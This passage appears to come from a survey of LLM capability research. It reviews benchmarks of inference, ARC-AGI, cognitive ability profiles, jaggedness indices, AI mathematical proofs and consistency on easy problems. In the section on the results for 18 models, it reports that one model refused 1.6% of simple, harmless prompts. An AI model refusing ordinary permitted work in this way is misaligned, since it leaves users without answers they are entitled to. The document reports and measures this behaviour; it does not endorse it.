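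| Study | Model | Deduction (%) | Induction (%) | Abduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 64.0 | 51.7 | 62.8 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Seed1.5-VL, thinking | 64.5 | 52.3 | 60.8 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Seed1.5-VL | 54.9 | 45.0 | 41.0 |
| Yuan and colleagues | GPT-4o | 29.0 | 34.7 | 27.9 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Human expert | 85.8 | 76.9 | 85.6 |
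| *ARCHE* | Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 56.9 | 55.5 | 72.5 |
| *ARCHE* | GPT-4o | 63.4 | 59.3 | 56.9 |
| Abe and colleagues | GPT-4, no examples | 72.2 | – | 41.7 |
| Abe and colleagues | GPT-4, eight examples | 95.8 | – | 28.7 |
| Abe and colleagues | Llama 3 70B, eight examples | 84.7 | – | 75.5 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did about equally well on deduction and abduction in the first study, but scored almost 16 points higher on abduction in the second. GPT-4o did best on induction in one study and on deduction in the other. These results suggest that models don't have a stable order of strengths by kind of inference, since the order changed with the test.

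In the first study, Gemini did worst on induction, scoring 12 points lower than on deduction. Most of this gap comes from the induction questions being harder, since the human expert also did worst on them. Gemini reached 75% of the expert's score on deduction, 67% on induction and 73% on abduction.

Yuan and colleagues call abduction a major bottleneck because the average closed-source model was 5 points behind on it and the average open-source model was 10 points behind. The gap was much smaller for the best thinking models. Seed1.5-VL, for example, trailed by 14 points without thinking and by less than 4 with it. In one of the abduction questions, the solver must find a checkmate in one move from a picture of a chessboard. This involves reading the board, trying a move, checking every escape square and starting again, and o4-mini wrote as many as 24,600 tokens (words or pieces of words)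 on it. Extra thinking time helps with this kind of search, whether or not the inference is classed as abduction.

*ARCHE* counts only steps that follow a required format, which distorts its results. Many of GPT-4o's steps did not follow the format and were excluded from the calculation, so the table overstates its performance. Grok 4 scored much lower than the older Grok 3 on deduction and induction, which the paper attributes to answers without valid reasoning.

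### Choosing an explanation and producing one

The most recent of these studies, *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026), covers only abduction and finds that results vary widely within it. It tested eight LLMs, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 27 datasets. It also tested Jev, the decision model from Šuppa and Kopčan's study.

The ART dataset gives the beginning and end of a short everyday story, and the solver has to say what happened in between. For example, someone might leave a bicycle outside a shop and later walk home. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) gave 120 people items from this dataset in a version where the solver chooses between two explanations. For the bicycle story, these could be that somebody stole the bicycle or that the owner bought milk. In the harder version, the solver writes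 an explanation. The average score in *AbductionBench* was 84.5% for choosing and 38.2% for writing.

Part of that gap comes from the scoring, since guessing earns 50% on the choosing task and almost nothing on the writing task. A judge model also compared each written explanation with a single reference answer, so a sensible explanation that differed from it could count as wrong. The earlier survey scored the same writing task by preference, and by that measure it is one of GPT-5.4's strengths, since the model's explanations won 71% of comparisons with the human-written ones.

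Medical diagnosis gives better evidence of a real gap, because each case has a definite answer. When ranking a list of candidate diseases, the strongest model in the survey placed the right one in its top three 98.7% of the time. The best result without a list was 63%.

The amount of evidence also matters. Jev scored 88.0% on e-CARE and 86.7% on ART, close to the best LLMs, but only 36.0% on long detective stories, where Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 73.3%. All three tests involve picking the best explanation from a list, so Jev probably scored lower on the detective stories because they require combining many clues.

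Another test gave models evidence about a cyberattack a few items at a time and asked them to name the attacker after each batch. In 78.5% of 400 runs, the model named the same group every time. It moved from a wrong first answer to a right final one in only seven runs. Failing to revise an explanation as evidence comes in would be a real weakness in abduction. However, Salimi and colleagues turned off the models' built-in reasoning for this test, or set it to the minimum where they could not turn it off, and ran each case only once per model. The test also depends on knowing how particular hacking groups behave.

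*Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) argues that that last problem affects many everyday abduction tests, which measure common knowledge together with reasoning. Its own test puts every necessary fact in the prompt, and models were highly accurate on simple cases that needed only one hypothesis.

### Beliefs about the content of a syllogism

Abe and colleagues compared deduction and abduction using syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion, to remove most differences in the knowledge required. They wrote 216 deduction problems, then swapped the second premise and the conclusion in each to make 216 abduction problems. GPT-4 scored 41.7% on abduction, which looks only a little better than the 33% expected from guessing among the three possible answers.

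In half of the abduction problems, one of the hypotheses explains the observation, and GPT-4 chose it in 90 of 108 cases. In the other half, the right answer is "Neither is a good explanation", and GPT-4 never chose it. One of these problems gives the rule that everything made in a certain restaurant is spicy and the observation that some cakes were made there. It follows that the cakes are spicy, but their spiciness doesn't explain where they were made. GPT-4 confused consequences of the observation with explanations for it, and a limit of 10 tokens per answer left it no room to work out the difference. Eight solved examples raised Llama 3 70B's accuracy on this half from 1% to 63% but barely helped GPT-4.

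The study also tested for a content effect, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its statements are believable. A syllogism's validity depends only on its form, so a false premise such as "all cats are birds" doesn't make it invalid. People often find it hard to ignore believability, and earlier studies had found the same bias in LLMs. In all eight comparisons on abduction (four models, with and without examples), accuracy was lower when the rule contradicted common beliefs.

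Most of these differences are small. GPT-4 without examples got 31 of 66 believable problems right and 23 of 66 unbelievable ones, a gap that could be due to chance. The clearest difference is in deduction by Llama 3 70B with examples, which got 60 of 66 believable problems right and 48 of 66 unbelievable ones. A model that makes this kind of error may be able to reason from premises but still have them overridden by its knowledge of the world. The paper appeared in 2026, but its models date from 2023 and 2024 and answered without thinking first, so its results don't show whether current models share the bias.

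### Induction from a few examples

Models' low scores rose faster on induction than on any other kind of inference. The evidence comes from ARC-AGI, a series of tests devised by the researcher François Chollet. An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by filling every closed shape with red. The solver then gets a new grid and must produce its partner, with every cell correct. At least two people without special training solved each puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

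ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. The player has to experiment to learn what each action does and what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. A player who takes many actions to find the rule is at a disadvantage. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that when the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every game, while leading models scored below 1%.

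| Test | Date | Model | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8 |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | March 2026 | Leading models | Below 1 |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9 |
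| ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100 |

The o3 score comes from Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). The GPT-6.2 Astra scores come from ARC Prize, which runs the tests, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

The tests require more than induction, so the early failures didn't show that models couldn't do it. People see a closed shape at a glance, but a model that receives the grid as rows of numbers has to work out which cells touch. In the games, *ARC-AGI-3* attributes the early gap partly to poor exploration, planning and revision of hypotheses.

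Comparing the two setups shows how much one of these other requirements affects the score. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to write down. The adapted setup preserved its earlier reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model was the same in both, so the increase from 62.7% to 99.9% comes from keeping track of earlier work. The adapted run was also cheaper, at $19,000 instead of $26,000.

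The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the lower figure as more honest. The lower figure is better for comparing models from different companies, since each gets the same minimal software. The higher figure seems fairer for judging whether the model can infer the rules of an unfamiliar game, because human players remember what they were thinking a minute ago. ARC Prize also found that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, and that it wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand.

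A more serious objection is that developers may have trained their models on similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that even carefully built fixed tests become vulnerable once training data targets them. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose over 18 months, which gave developers plenty of time for such training. The games are harder to prepare for, though developers could have built practice games.

Other systems also improved. In ARC Prize's competition for systems that work offline, the best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The best entry on ARC-AGI-3 reached 73%. Some of the methods learn each puzzle's rule by training further on its examples while solving it. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that this approach can beat models that rely on earlier training alone.

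It is less clear how far the skill extends beyond puzzles and games. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of LLMs, was impressed by GPT-6 Astra's explicit models of the games, but in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls their robustness the key unknown and expects trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. ARC's worlds are small, have exact rules and give clear feedback. Many real inductions, such as working out from a few customers why sales are falling, have none of these advantages.

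### The claim of ability inversion

Fang and colleagues describe an "ability inversion," in which models are better at advanced work than at basic operations. This is a stronger claim than unevenness because it specifies which kinds of ability are weaker. Their taxonomy puts perception, attention and memory in the bottom layer, language and reasoning in the middle, and planning and moral judgement, among others, at the top. They base this order on how abilities develop and support one another in people. They do not assume that LLMs are built the same way, and they acknowledge that they have not validated the proposed dependencies.

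They counted what 15,934 research papers study, but did not test any models for inversion. They cite two papers from 2024 for the claim, one on failures at counting and simple manipulation of symbols, and one on scores that drop when researchers change the rules of a familiar task. Both papers came out before any of the models in the ARC table.

Some of Bang and colleagues' results fit the claim. ChatGPT solved all 30 letter-string analogies but only 5 of 20 problems with clock positions, though most adults would find the clock problems easier. Other results do not fit. ChatGPT did well on simple deductions and common sense and badly on mathematics and on combining several facts, much as a person might.

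The claim also has a logical problem. If an advanced task depended on a basic operation, a model that couldn't perform the operation would fail the task too. A model that passes the task but fails the operation on its own either does the task another way or can perform the operation only as part of the task. Telling these apart requires testing the same model on the operation alone and on a harder task that includes it as a step. A count of papers or a list of separate benchmark scores can't show which explanation is right.

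## Ability profiles measured against people

It is hard to see a pattern of strengths and weaknesses in results from unrelated benchmarks. A more systematic method is to choose a set of abilities in advance, test one model on all of them and compare each result with what people can do. This produces a profile, which shows the model's scores on each ability side by side. Psychologists have tested people this way for about a century, and researchers have begun to do the same for LLMs.

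### Ten domains of human cognition

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make AGI measurable, the paper takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most major intelligence tests for people. Psychologists built the theory with factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. For example, people who do well on one memory test tend to do well on others, so the theory treats memory as an ability.

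The framework has ten domains, each worth 10% of the total.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
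| Working memory | Put four nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a grocery list from an earlier conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid made-up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the shape that matches a rotated one | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
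| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The total more than doubled from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but the profile did not become more even. The standard deviation across the ten domains rose slightly, from 2.7 points to 3.1. At least 12 of the 30 points that GPT-5 added came from subtests involving images or sound, which the version of GPT-4 that the team assessed could not process.

Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new information and keep it. Sample questions ask for the name of somebody the user met yesterday, or for the main conflict in a film from last weekend. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this deficit to amnesia. Developers work around it by having the model reread long stretches of earlier text or search stored documents. The team calls such workarounds "capability contortions" and argues that rereading takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need days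 or weeks of accumulated context. Both models also earned none of the four points for avoiding made-up facts.

These scores are less precise than they appear. The framework describes tasks but does not specify the questions, and anyone can grade a model by hand, so two graders could reach different totals. A score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every domain, so an ordinary graduate would probably score lower. Each domain is also capped at 10 points. GPT-5 already has all 10 in mathematics, so a model that proved new theorems would score no higher in that domain.

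The project website of Hendrycks and colleagues gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and some of the gaps have since narrowed. GPT-5 got half the points for induction and none for adaptation (inferring an unstated rule from feedback). The ARC-AGI-3 games require both. GPT-6 Astra's results disproved ARC Prize's expectation that models would still need more actions than people even once they could win. Models have also become faster at operating a computer, although they are still slow. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

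### Eight capabilities inferred from existing benchmarks

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, wanted to help employers decide which work to give to AI. They explain their approach with an analogy to high jumping. An athlete's ability to clear two metres is a better predictor of the next jump than an 85% success rate on past attempts, because that rate depends on how high the bar was set.

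The team took 19,535 questions from 22 benchmarks. Two LLMs rated how much each question required each of 18 capabilities, on a scale from 0 (not needed) to 5. The team dropped two capabilities on which the raters did not agree. It merged the other 16 into eight, because questions that required one often required several others too.

A statistical model then links capabilities to answers. For each capability that a question requires, the margin *m* is the system's capability minus the question's demand. The margins combine into a single number *z*:

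*z* = *α* − log(average of *e*^(−*m*))

The chance of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*)), and *α* is a constant shared by all the systems. Suppose a question requires language at level 2 and planning at level 3, and a system has level 4 in language and level 2 in planning. The margins are +2 and −1. Their plain average is 0.5, but the formula gives −0.36 because it puts more weight on the weaker capability. If *α* is zero, the chance of success is 41%, compared with 62% using the plain average. The team estimates each system's capabilities by finding the levels that best explain its right and wrong answers.

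The table shows the average estimates for six systems, three from Google and three from OpenAI.

| Capability | Estimated level | Accuracy on questions that need it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (general knowledge) | 5.59 | 59.0 |
| Social cognition | 4.08 | 65.2 |
| Language | 4.02 | 58.8 |
| Information integration and control | 3.70 | 58.8 |
| Episodic memory (particular events) | 3.23 | 56.0 |
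| Action planning and simulation | 1.99 | 57.3 |
| Instrumental reasoning | 1.22 | 56.8 |
| Object permanence (tracking things out of view) | 0.29 | 45.8 |

All six profiles had a similar shape, and semantic memory ranked first in five of them. The best systems stood out more in planning and control than in knowledge. In planning, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 and the next-best system 2.37.

The team also asked 410 employees which capabilities their work required and combined the answers with the profiles. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked as the most suitable system for all 18 work activities in the survey. When profiles have similar shapes, the system that is stronger overall tends to be the most suitable for every task, so matching models to tasks helps little. The suitability scores only rank the systems and do not estimate how likely a system is to do a job well.

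Differences between systems are more reliable than differences between capabilities. Prunty and colleagues do not assume that level 4 in one capability is as demanding as level 4 in another. If the raters gave low levels to hard object-permanence questions, every system would look weak at object permanence, and this alone would make the profiles look alike. Accuracy varied much less than the ability estimates did, and the three weakest capabilities were also the hardest to separate statistically from the others. Still, accuracy was lowest on the object-permanence questions, so that weakness is probably real.

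This battery relates to human ability only through its rating scale. Level 1 is a demand that most adults could meet, and level 5 is one that only a small minority could. The team set these levels by intuition and left testing people to future work.

### An index of jaggedness

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose using measured human scores as the baseline. They work at Google DeepMind but present the proposal as their own opinion. For each task, they take the model's score *x*, the human average *μ* and the human standard deviation *σ*, and compute:

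*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

A *z* of 1 means that the model is one standard deviation above the human average. Values are cut off at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one vastly superhuman skill doesn't outweigh the rest. The list of *z* values is the model's "jaggedness profile". Their standard deviation is the "jaggedness index", *J*, and the change in *J* from one model generation to the next is the trend. A model that is equally far above people on every task, or equally far below them, has a *J* of zero.

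Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with AIME 2025, a 15-problem mathematics competition, and with ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the grid puzzles.

| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 (*z* = 1.99) | 14.25 (*z* = 2.29) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8 | 41% (*z* = −1.02) | 75% (*z* = 0.47) |
| *J* | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

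The index fell by about 0.6, so the newer model is smoother, mainly because it caught up on the puzzles.

The index depends heavily on the human baseline. Morris and colleagues treat the AIME entrants as experts, but the puzzle scores do not come from experts. If the models were compared with ordinary adults in mathematics, both would probably reach the limit of 3, and Gemini 3 Pro's index would be 1.27 instead of 0.91. The tests' maximum scores also affect the index. A model with full marks on both tests would have *z* values of 2.50 and 1.57 and an index of 0.47, so even perfect results would count as slightly jagged.

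People's abilities are uneven too. Morris and colleagues answer this objection to the comparison by saying that their baseline is a group average, so a model counts as jagged only where its pattern differs from the typical human one. This accounts for tasks that most people find hard, but individuals also have strengths and weaknesses relative to the average, so a model could differ from the average no more than most individuals do.

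The worked example can be used to estimate roughly how unusual each model's unevenness would be among people. Assume that people's scores on the two tests are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.5. About 3 people in 1,000 would then have a gap between their two *z* values as large as Gemini 2.5 Pro's (3.0), and about 7 in 100 would have one as large as that of the newer Gemini 3 Pro (1.8). Two tasks are far too few to show whether the models are more uneven than people, but the same comparison could be made with a larger profile.

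### Mastery in mathematics

Test batteries with capped scores can't show whether a model has become a master of any task. In 2023, ChatGPT scored 12 points below the best specialised system on school arithmetic. By late 2026, models were solving problems that mathematicians had worked on for generations without success.

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic released a solution to the invariant subspace problem by an internal Claude model. An operator is a rule that transforms the points of a space. The problem is whether every operator of a certain well-behaved kind, on a space with infinitely many dimensions, must map some smaller part of the space into itself, other than the part that contains only zero. Claude constructed an operator that doesn't, so the answer is no. Antipov (2026) reports in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* ("5 pages against a century of research") that the argument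 takes five pages.

Anthropic also published a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) rebuilt this version, which passed three separate proof checkers, and confirmed that it addresses the right question. Mathematicians already had counterexamples for Banach spaces, a broader class, but the problem had remained open for Hilbert spaces.

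In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is more than 250,000 pages long and comes with millions of lines of Lean code, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*.

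These results show that "master of none" is not true of models in mathematics when they are compared with people. They are the models' best results, though, and don't show how often a model succeeds on a research problem. The models also had help from Alpöge, who worked on the Riemann proof throughout, and from Anthropic's researchers, who checked the invariant subspace paper and improved its presentation. But human mathematicians also earn their reputations from their best results, often with help from colleagues, so it would be odd to hold models to a stricter standard.

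### Judging research proposals

Researchers also have to decide which projects are worth doing, and a proof checker can't verify those decisions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher had preferred.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, each in response to a question about a research problem. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence.

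The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, only narrowly better than the 50% expected from guessing, given a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The team estimated that other researchers would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time, based on the scores of researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the researcher who set the answer. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though they were among the best models on general benchmarks of independent work.

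Fable 5 scored 60% overall and 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. This implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right, in which both proposals answered the same question. That is well below chance, which suggests a consistent bias. Models tended to favour the proposal that answered the question better, even though they, like the researchers, had been instructed not to focus on this. When the team removed the question from the prompt, models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points, so at least part of the shortfall comes from applying the wrong criterion.

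A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong asked whether the comparison was fair, since the researchers could discuss and revise their judgments and the models could not. The concern is partly justified, because before the discussions researchers agreed with one another on only 53% of pairs of proposals for the same question, barely better than guessing. The 77% figure comes from researchers who had discussed the proposals, on pairs that the team had selected for being clear. It also measures agreement with other researchers, and the proposal they prefer won't always lead to the better research.

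*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares research proposals written by models with 2026 papers from the same fields. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four research areas, working from research literature up to 2025. The models took up much the same tasks and methods as the researchers, but they rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches.

Experts also reviewed proposals and papers without knowing which came from AI, because differing from people isn't necessarily a fault. The AI proposals scored below the human papers, by the least in presentation and the most in expected success. The AI proposals with ideas that no human paper shared did worst, which counts against the suggestion that models were finding good directions people had overlooked. The comparison probably favours people somewhat, because published papers tend to be the projects that worked.

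Mowshowitz describes a similar contrast in everyday use of GPT-6.2 Astra, which can solve extremely hard problems but often struggles to work out what the user wants. This is one commentator's impression, but it fits the *TASTE* finding that models put too much weight on the wrong part of their instructions.

### Whether human tests suit machines

Psychologists can treat a short test as a measure of memory or reasoning because they have studied how people's results on many such tests relate. The same test may measure something else in an LLM. Prunty and colleagues point out that psychological tests are usually small and that models have probably seen them, or close copies, in training. A model may also reach the right answer differently from a person. For example, it might score high on a test of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and believe, by matching the questions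 to familiar examples, and might not do as well in a new situation.

Hendrycks and colleagues try to guard against this by specifying tasks instead of fixed questions, and they recommend rewording questions to catch memorised answers. Prunty and colleagues use large AI benchmarks in place of psychological tests. They have LLMs rate the questions, which looks circular, but they argue that the LLMs only apply rubrics written by people. They acknowledge that their method can't solve a deeper problem, which is that a rating describes what a task demands of a person, and a model might do the same task differently. Human programmers rely heavily on planning, for example, while a model may write the same program mostly by matching patterns. Only results from real use can show where the ratings are misleading for models.

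An ability profile also depends on what counts as part of the model. Prunty and colleagues note that a program that monitors what is happening in the background can effectively supply object permanence. Someone who asks for yesterday's grocery list wants the right list and probably doesn't care whether the model or a separate database stored it. A zero for long-term memory may be accurate for the model alone but wrong for a product built around it.

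A profile's shape depends largely on which abilities are tested. GPT-5 earned 36 of the 40 points for knowledge, language, mathematics and reasoning but only 21 of the 60 for everything else, so a set of tests without sound or reaction times would make it look much more even. Morris and colleagues discuss three kinds of list. Lists of cognitive abilities are short and have research behind them, but they can miss abilities that people lack. Lists of practical skills such as coding mean more to users, but they can be very long, and one catalogue has about 14,000 entries. A list based on how people currently use AI would suit policymakers but would need constant revision.

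The ten domains are based on a theory that psychologists developed to describe people, so nobody chose its categories to make LLMs look good or bad. Hendrycks and colleagues chose the equal weights themselves and accept that other weights could be reasonable. They recommend publishing the whole profile, because a system could score 90% overall and still be badly impaired by having no long-term memory.

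Comparing test batteries helps show which features of a profile depend on the test. Hendrycks and colleagues and Prunty and colleagues both found models strong in general knowledge and language. On planning, GPT-5 earned full marks in Hendrycks and colleagues' battery, but the six systems Prunty and colleagues tested were generally weak. The two studies tested different models. Planning was also worth only one point out of 100 in Hendrycks and colleagues' battery, so full marks are weak evidence that GPT-5 could plan a long piece of work.

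## Repeated and reworded versions of easy tasks

An ability profile has one score per ability, so it doesn't show whether a model that solves a problem once would solve it again, or would solve it with different names and numbers. Researchers test this by repeating and rewording questions. Easy questions are best for this because people assume that anyone who can solve an easy problem once can solve it every time.

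### Several correct answers in a row

Suppose a model has a 97% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Its pass@4 (the chance of at least one correct answer in four attempts) is 1 − 0.03⁴, or almost 100%, and its pass^4 (the chance that all four are correct) is 0.97⁴, or 88.5%. The chance of 16 correct answers in a row is 0.97¹⁶, or 61%.

Nobody can observe a model's chance of success directly, so researchers estimate these quantities from a limited number of attempts. For *Humanity's First Exam*, the Google DeepMind benchmark of elementary problems, Kelly and colleagues put each prompt to each model six times and counted the correct answers, *c*. They then calculated how four answers picked at random from those six would turn out:

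pass@4 = 1 − C(6 − *c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

pass^4 = C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, and it is zero when *b* is larger than *a*. There are 15 ways to choose four answers from six. If five of the six answers are correct, every choice of four includes at least one correct answer, so pass@4 is 100%. Only 5 of the 15 choices contain only correct answers, so pass^4 is 33%.

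### Easy problems that models had failed

The benchmark has 544 prompts in 20 subcategories, such as counting objects, sorting lists and reading charts. The prompts form 136 families, each with an original problem, called the seed, and three variants that require the same skill. In one family, the pictures show phrases in letters of different colours. The seed asks for the colour of the second letter in every word, and the variants ask about the third letter, every vowel or the second consonant. Some variants are slightly more than rewordings, because finding the second consonant takes an extra step.

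Each seed problem had to be easy for people, and one where a leading model's failure would look absurd. Kelly and colleagues tried each seed four times on each of five models and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. They tested the variants similarly on seven models and kept only those that caused at least one failure.

The scores don't estimate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because the team discarded every problem that all five models solved every time, and these may be the great majority of easy problems. Sixteen of the 18 models in the main results came out after the team finished collecting problems, so the team did not choose problems based on those models' failures. But all 18 come from the same three companies as the models in the trials and probably share some of their weaknesses.

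The filter also tends to keep problems that models solve inconsistently. A model that solves a problem 80% of the time has a 59% chance of failing at least once in four attempts, and one failure by any of the five models was enough to keep the problem.

### Results for 18 models

The models worked without tools. The table shows ten of them, each at the highest reasoning setting the team tried. All figures are percentages.

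| Model | One answer (pass@1) | At least one of four (pass@4) | All four (pass^4) | All 16 in a family (family pass^4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.9 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 98.4 | 95.8 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 97.9 | 95.6 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 98.0 | 94.9 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 97.0 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 95.3 | 91.5 | 73.7 |
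| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 94.2 | 87.8 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1 | 91.9 | 81.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8 | 85.4 | 60.9 | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 83.6 | 52.6 | 18.6 |

The last column, family pass^4, is the strictest measure because it requires four correct answers to each of the four prompts in a family. Family pass@4 requires only one correct answer among those 16. The top five models reached 100% on family pass@4 and averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. The difference between the two measures ranges from 7.6 points for GPT-6.2 Astra to 80.1 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

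The 85.8% should be compared with 61%, the chance of getting all 16 answers required for family pass^4 right if attempts were independent. The 88.5% calculated above is the chance of getting four out of four right. The top models do much better than 61% because their errors cluster on a few prompts, which they fail repeatedly, while they solve most others every time. On average, they answered the same prompt correctly four times out of four in 95.5% of cases, well above the 88.5% expected from independent attempts.

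Small differences between models on a single try become large ones over 16 tries. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one try and 29.4 points behind on family pass^4. Part of that gap comes from refusals, which the team counted as failures. Opus 5.5 declined to answer 1.6% of the time. Counting refusals and cut-off answers as correct would raise its family score from 63.0% to 67.4%.

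It is unclear how people would do by the same standard, because nobody answered a prompt more than once and people saw only the seeds. Four people tried each seed, and all four were correct on 86 of the 136 (63%). One person answering four times would probably be more consistent than four different people, but a perfect score would be hard for a person too.

### Pictures and extra reasoning

Errors of visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Claude Fable 5.2, one of the tested models, assigned these causes, and Gemini 4 Carbon agreed in 84% of cases when it repeated the classification. The 73% is partly due to the make-up of the test, since 58% of the prompts include an image, but the models also did worse on prompts with images. Among the top nine models, family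 pass^4 ranged from 83% to 97% on text-only families and from 64% to 89% on families with images.

People were more accurate on the vision seeds (84%) than on the seeds that involved mathematics or step-by-step procedures (76%), while the models showed the opposite pattern, averaging 83% and 98%. The human figures cover all 315 candidate seeds and the model figures only the 136 in the final test, so the order of the categories is more informative than the percentages. Most of the human errors were slips. For example, three of four people left out or added a letter when listing the capital letters in a sentence.

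Extra reasoning helped much more with text than with pictures. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its family pass^4 rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematics and procedures but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. Across the 18 models, the average gain was 28.5 points on following constraints and 1.9 points on counting objects. This is likely because a model can recheck each letter of a word by writing it out, but more writing can't recover a detail it misread in the picture. Some models gained nothing overall. Gemini 4 Neon, for example, scored slightly lower at its highest setting than at its lowest, though the difference could be due to chance.

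### Missing ability and inconsistent ability

A model may fail a problem because it can't solve that kind of problem at all, or because it can solve it only some of the time. Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the ability, because the top 12 scored between 99.3% and 100% on family pass@4.

This is weak evidence, because the model needed only one correct answer in 16. A program that guessed among four options would get at least one right 99% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁶). Many of the exam's answers are harder to guess, but 40% of the failures were near misses, such as a count that was off by one, and a model that counts only roughly will sometimes get the right number. A correct answer to one variant also doesn't prove that the model can solve the other three. A model that always solves three of the prompts and never solves the fourth would score 100% on family pass@4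 and zero on family pass^4, even though repeated attempts at each prompt always give the same result.

The team learned more from repeated attempts at a single prompt. About half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts that a model failed on all six attempts, and the other half from prompts that it sometimes solved. GPT-6.2 Astra is an exception. Its pass@4 is 97.9% and its pass^4 is only 0.4 points lower, so it has almost no inconsistent failures and fails about 2% of the prompts nearly every time. At low reasoning effort, its pass@4 was the same but its pass^4 was only 90.7%, so extra reasoning removed most of its inconsistent failures and had no visible effect on the persistent ones.

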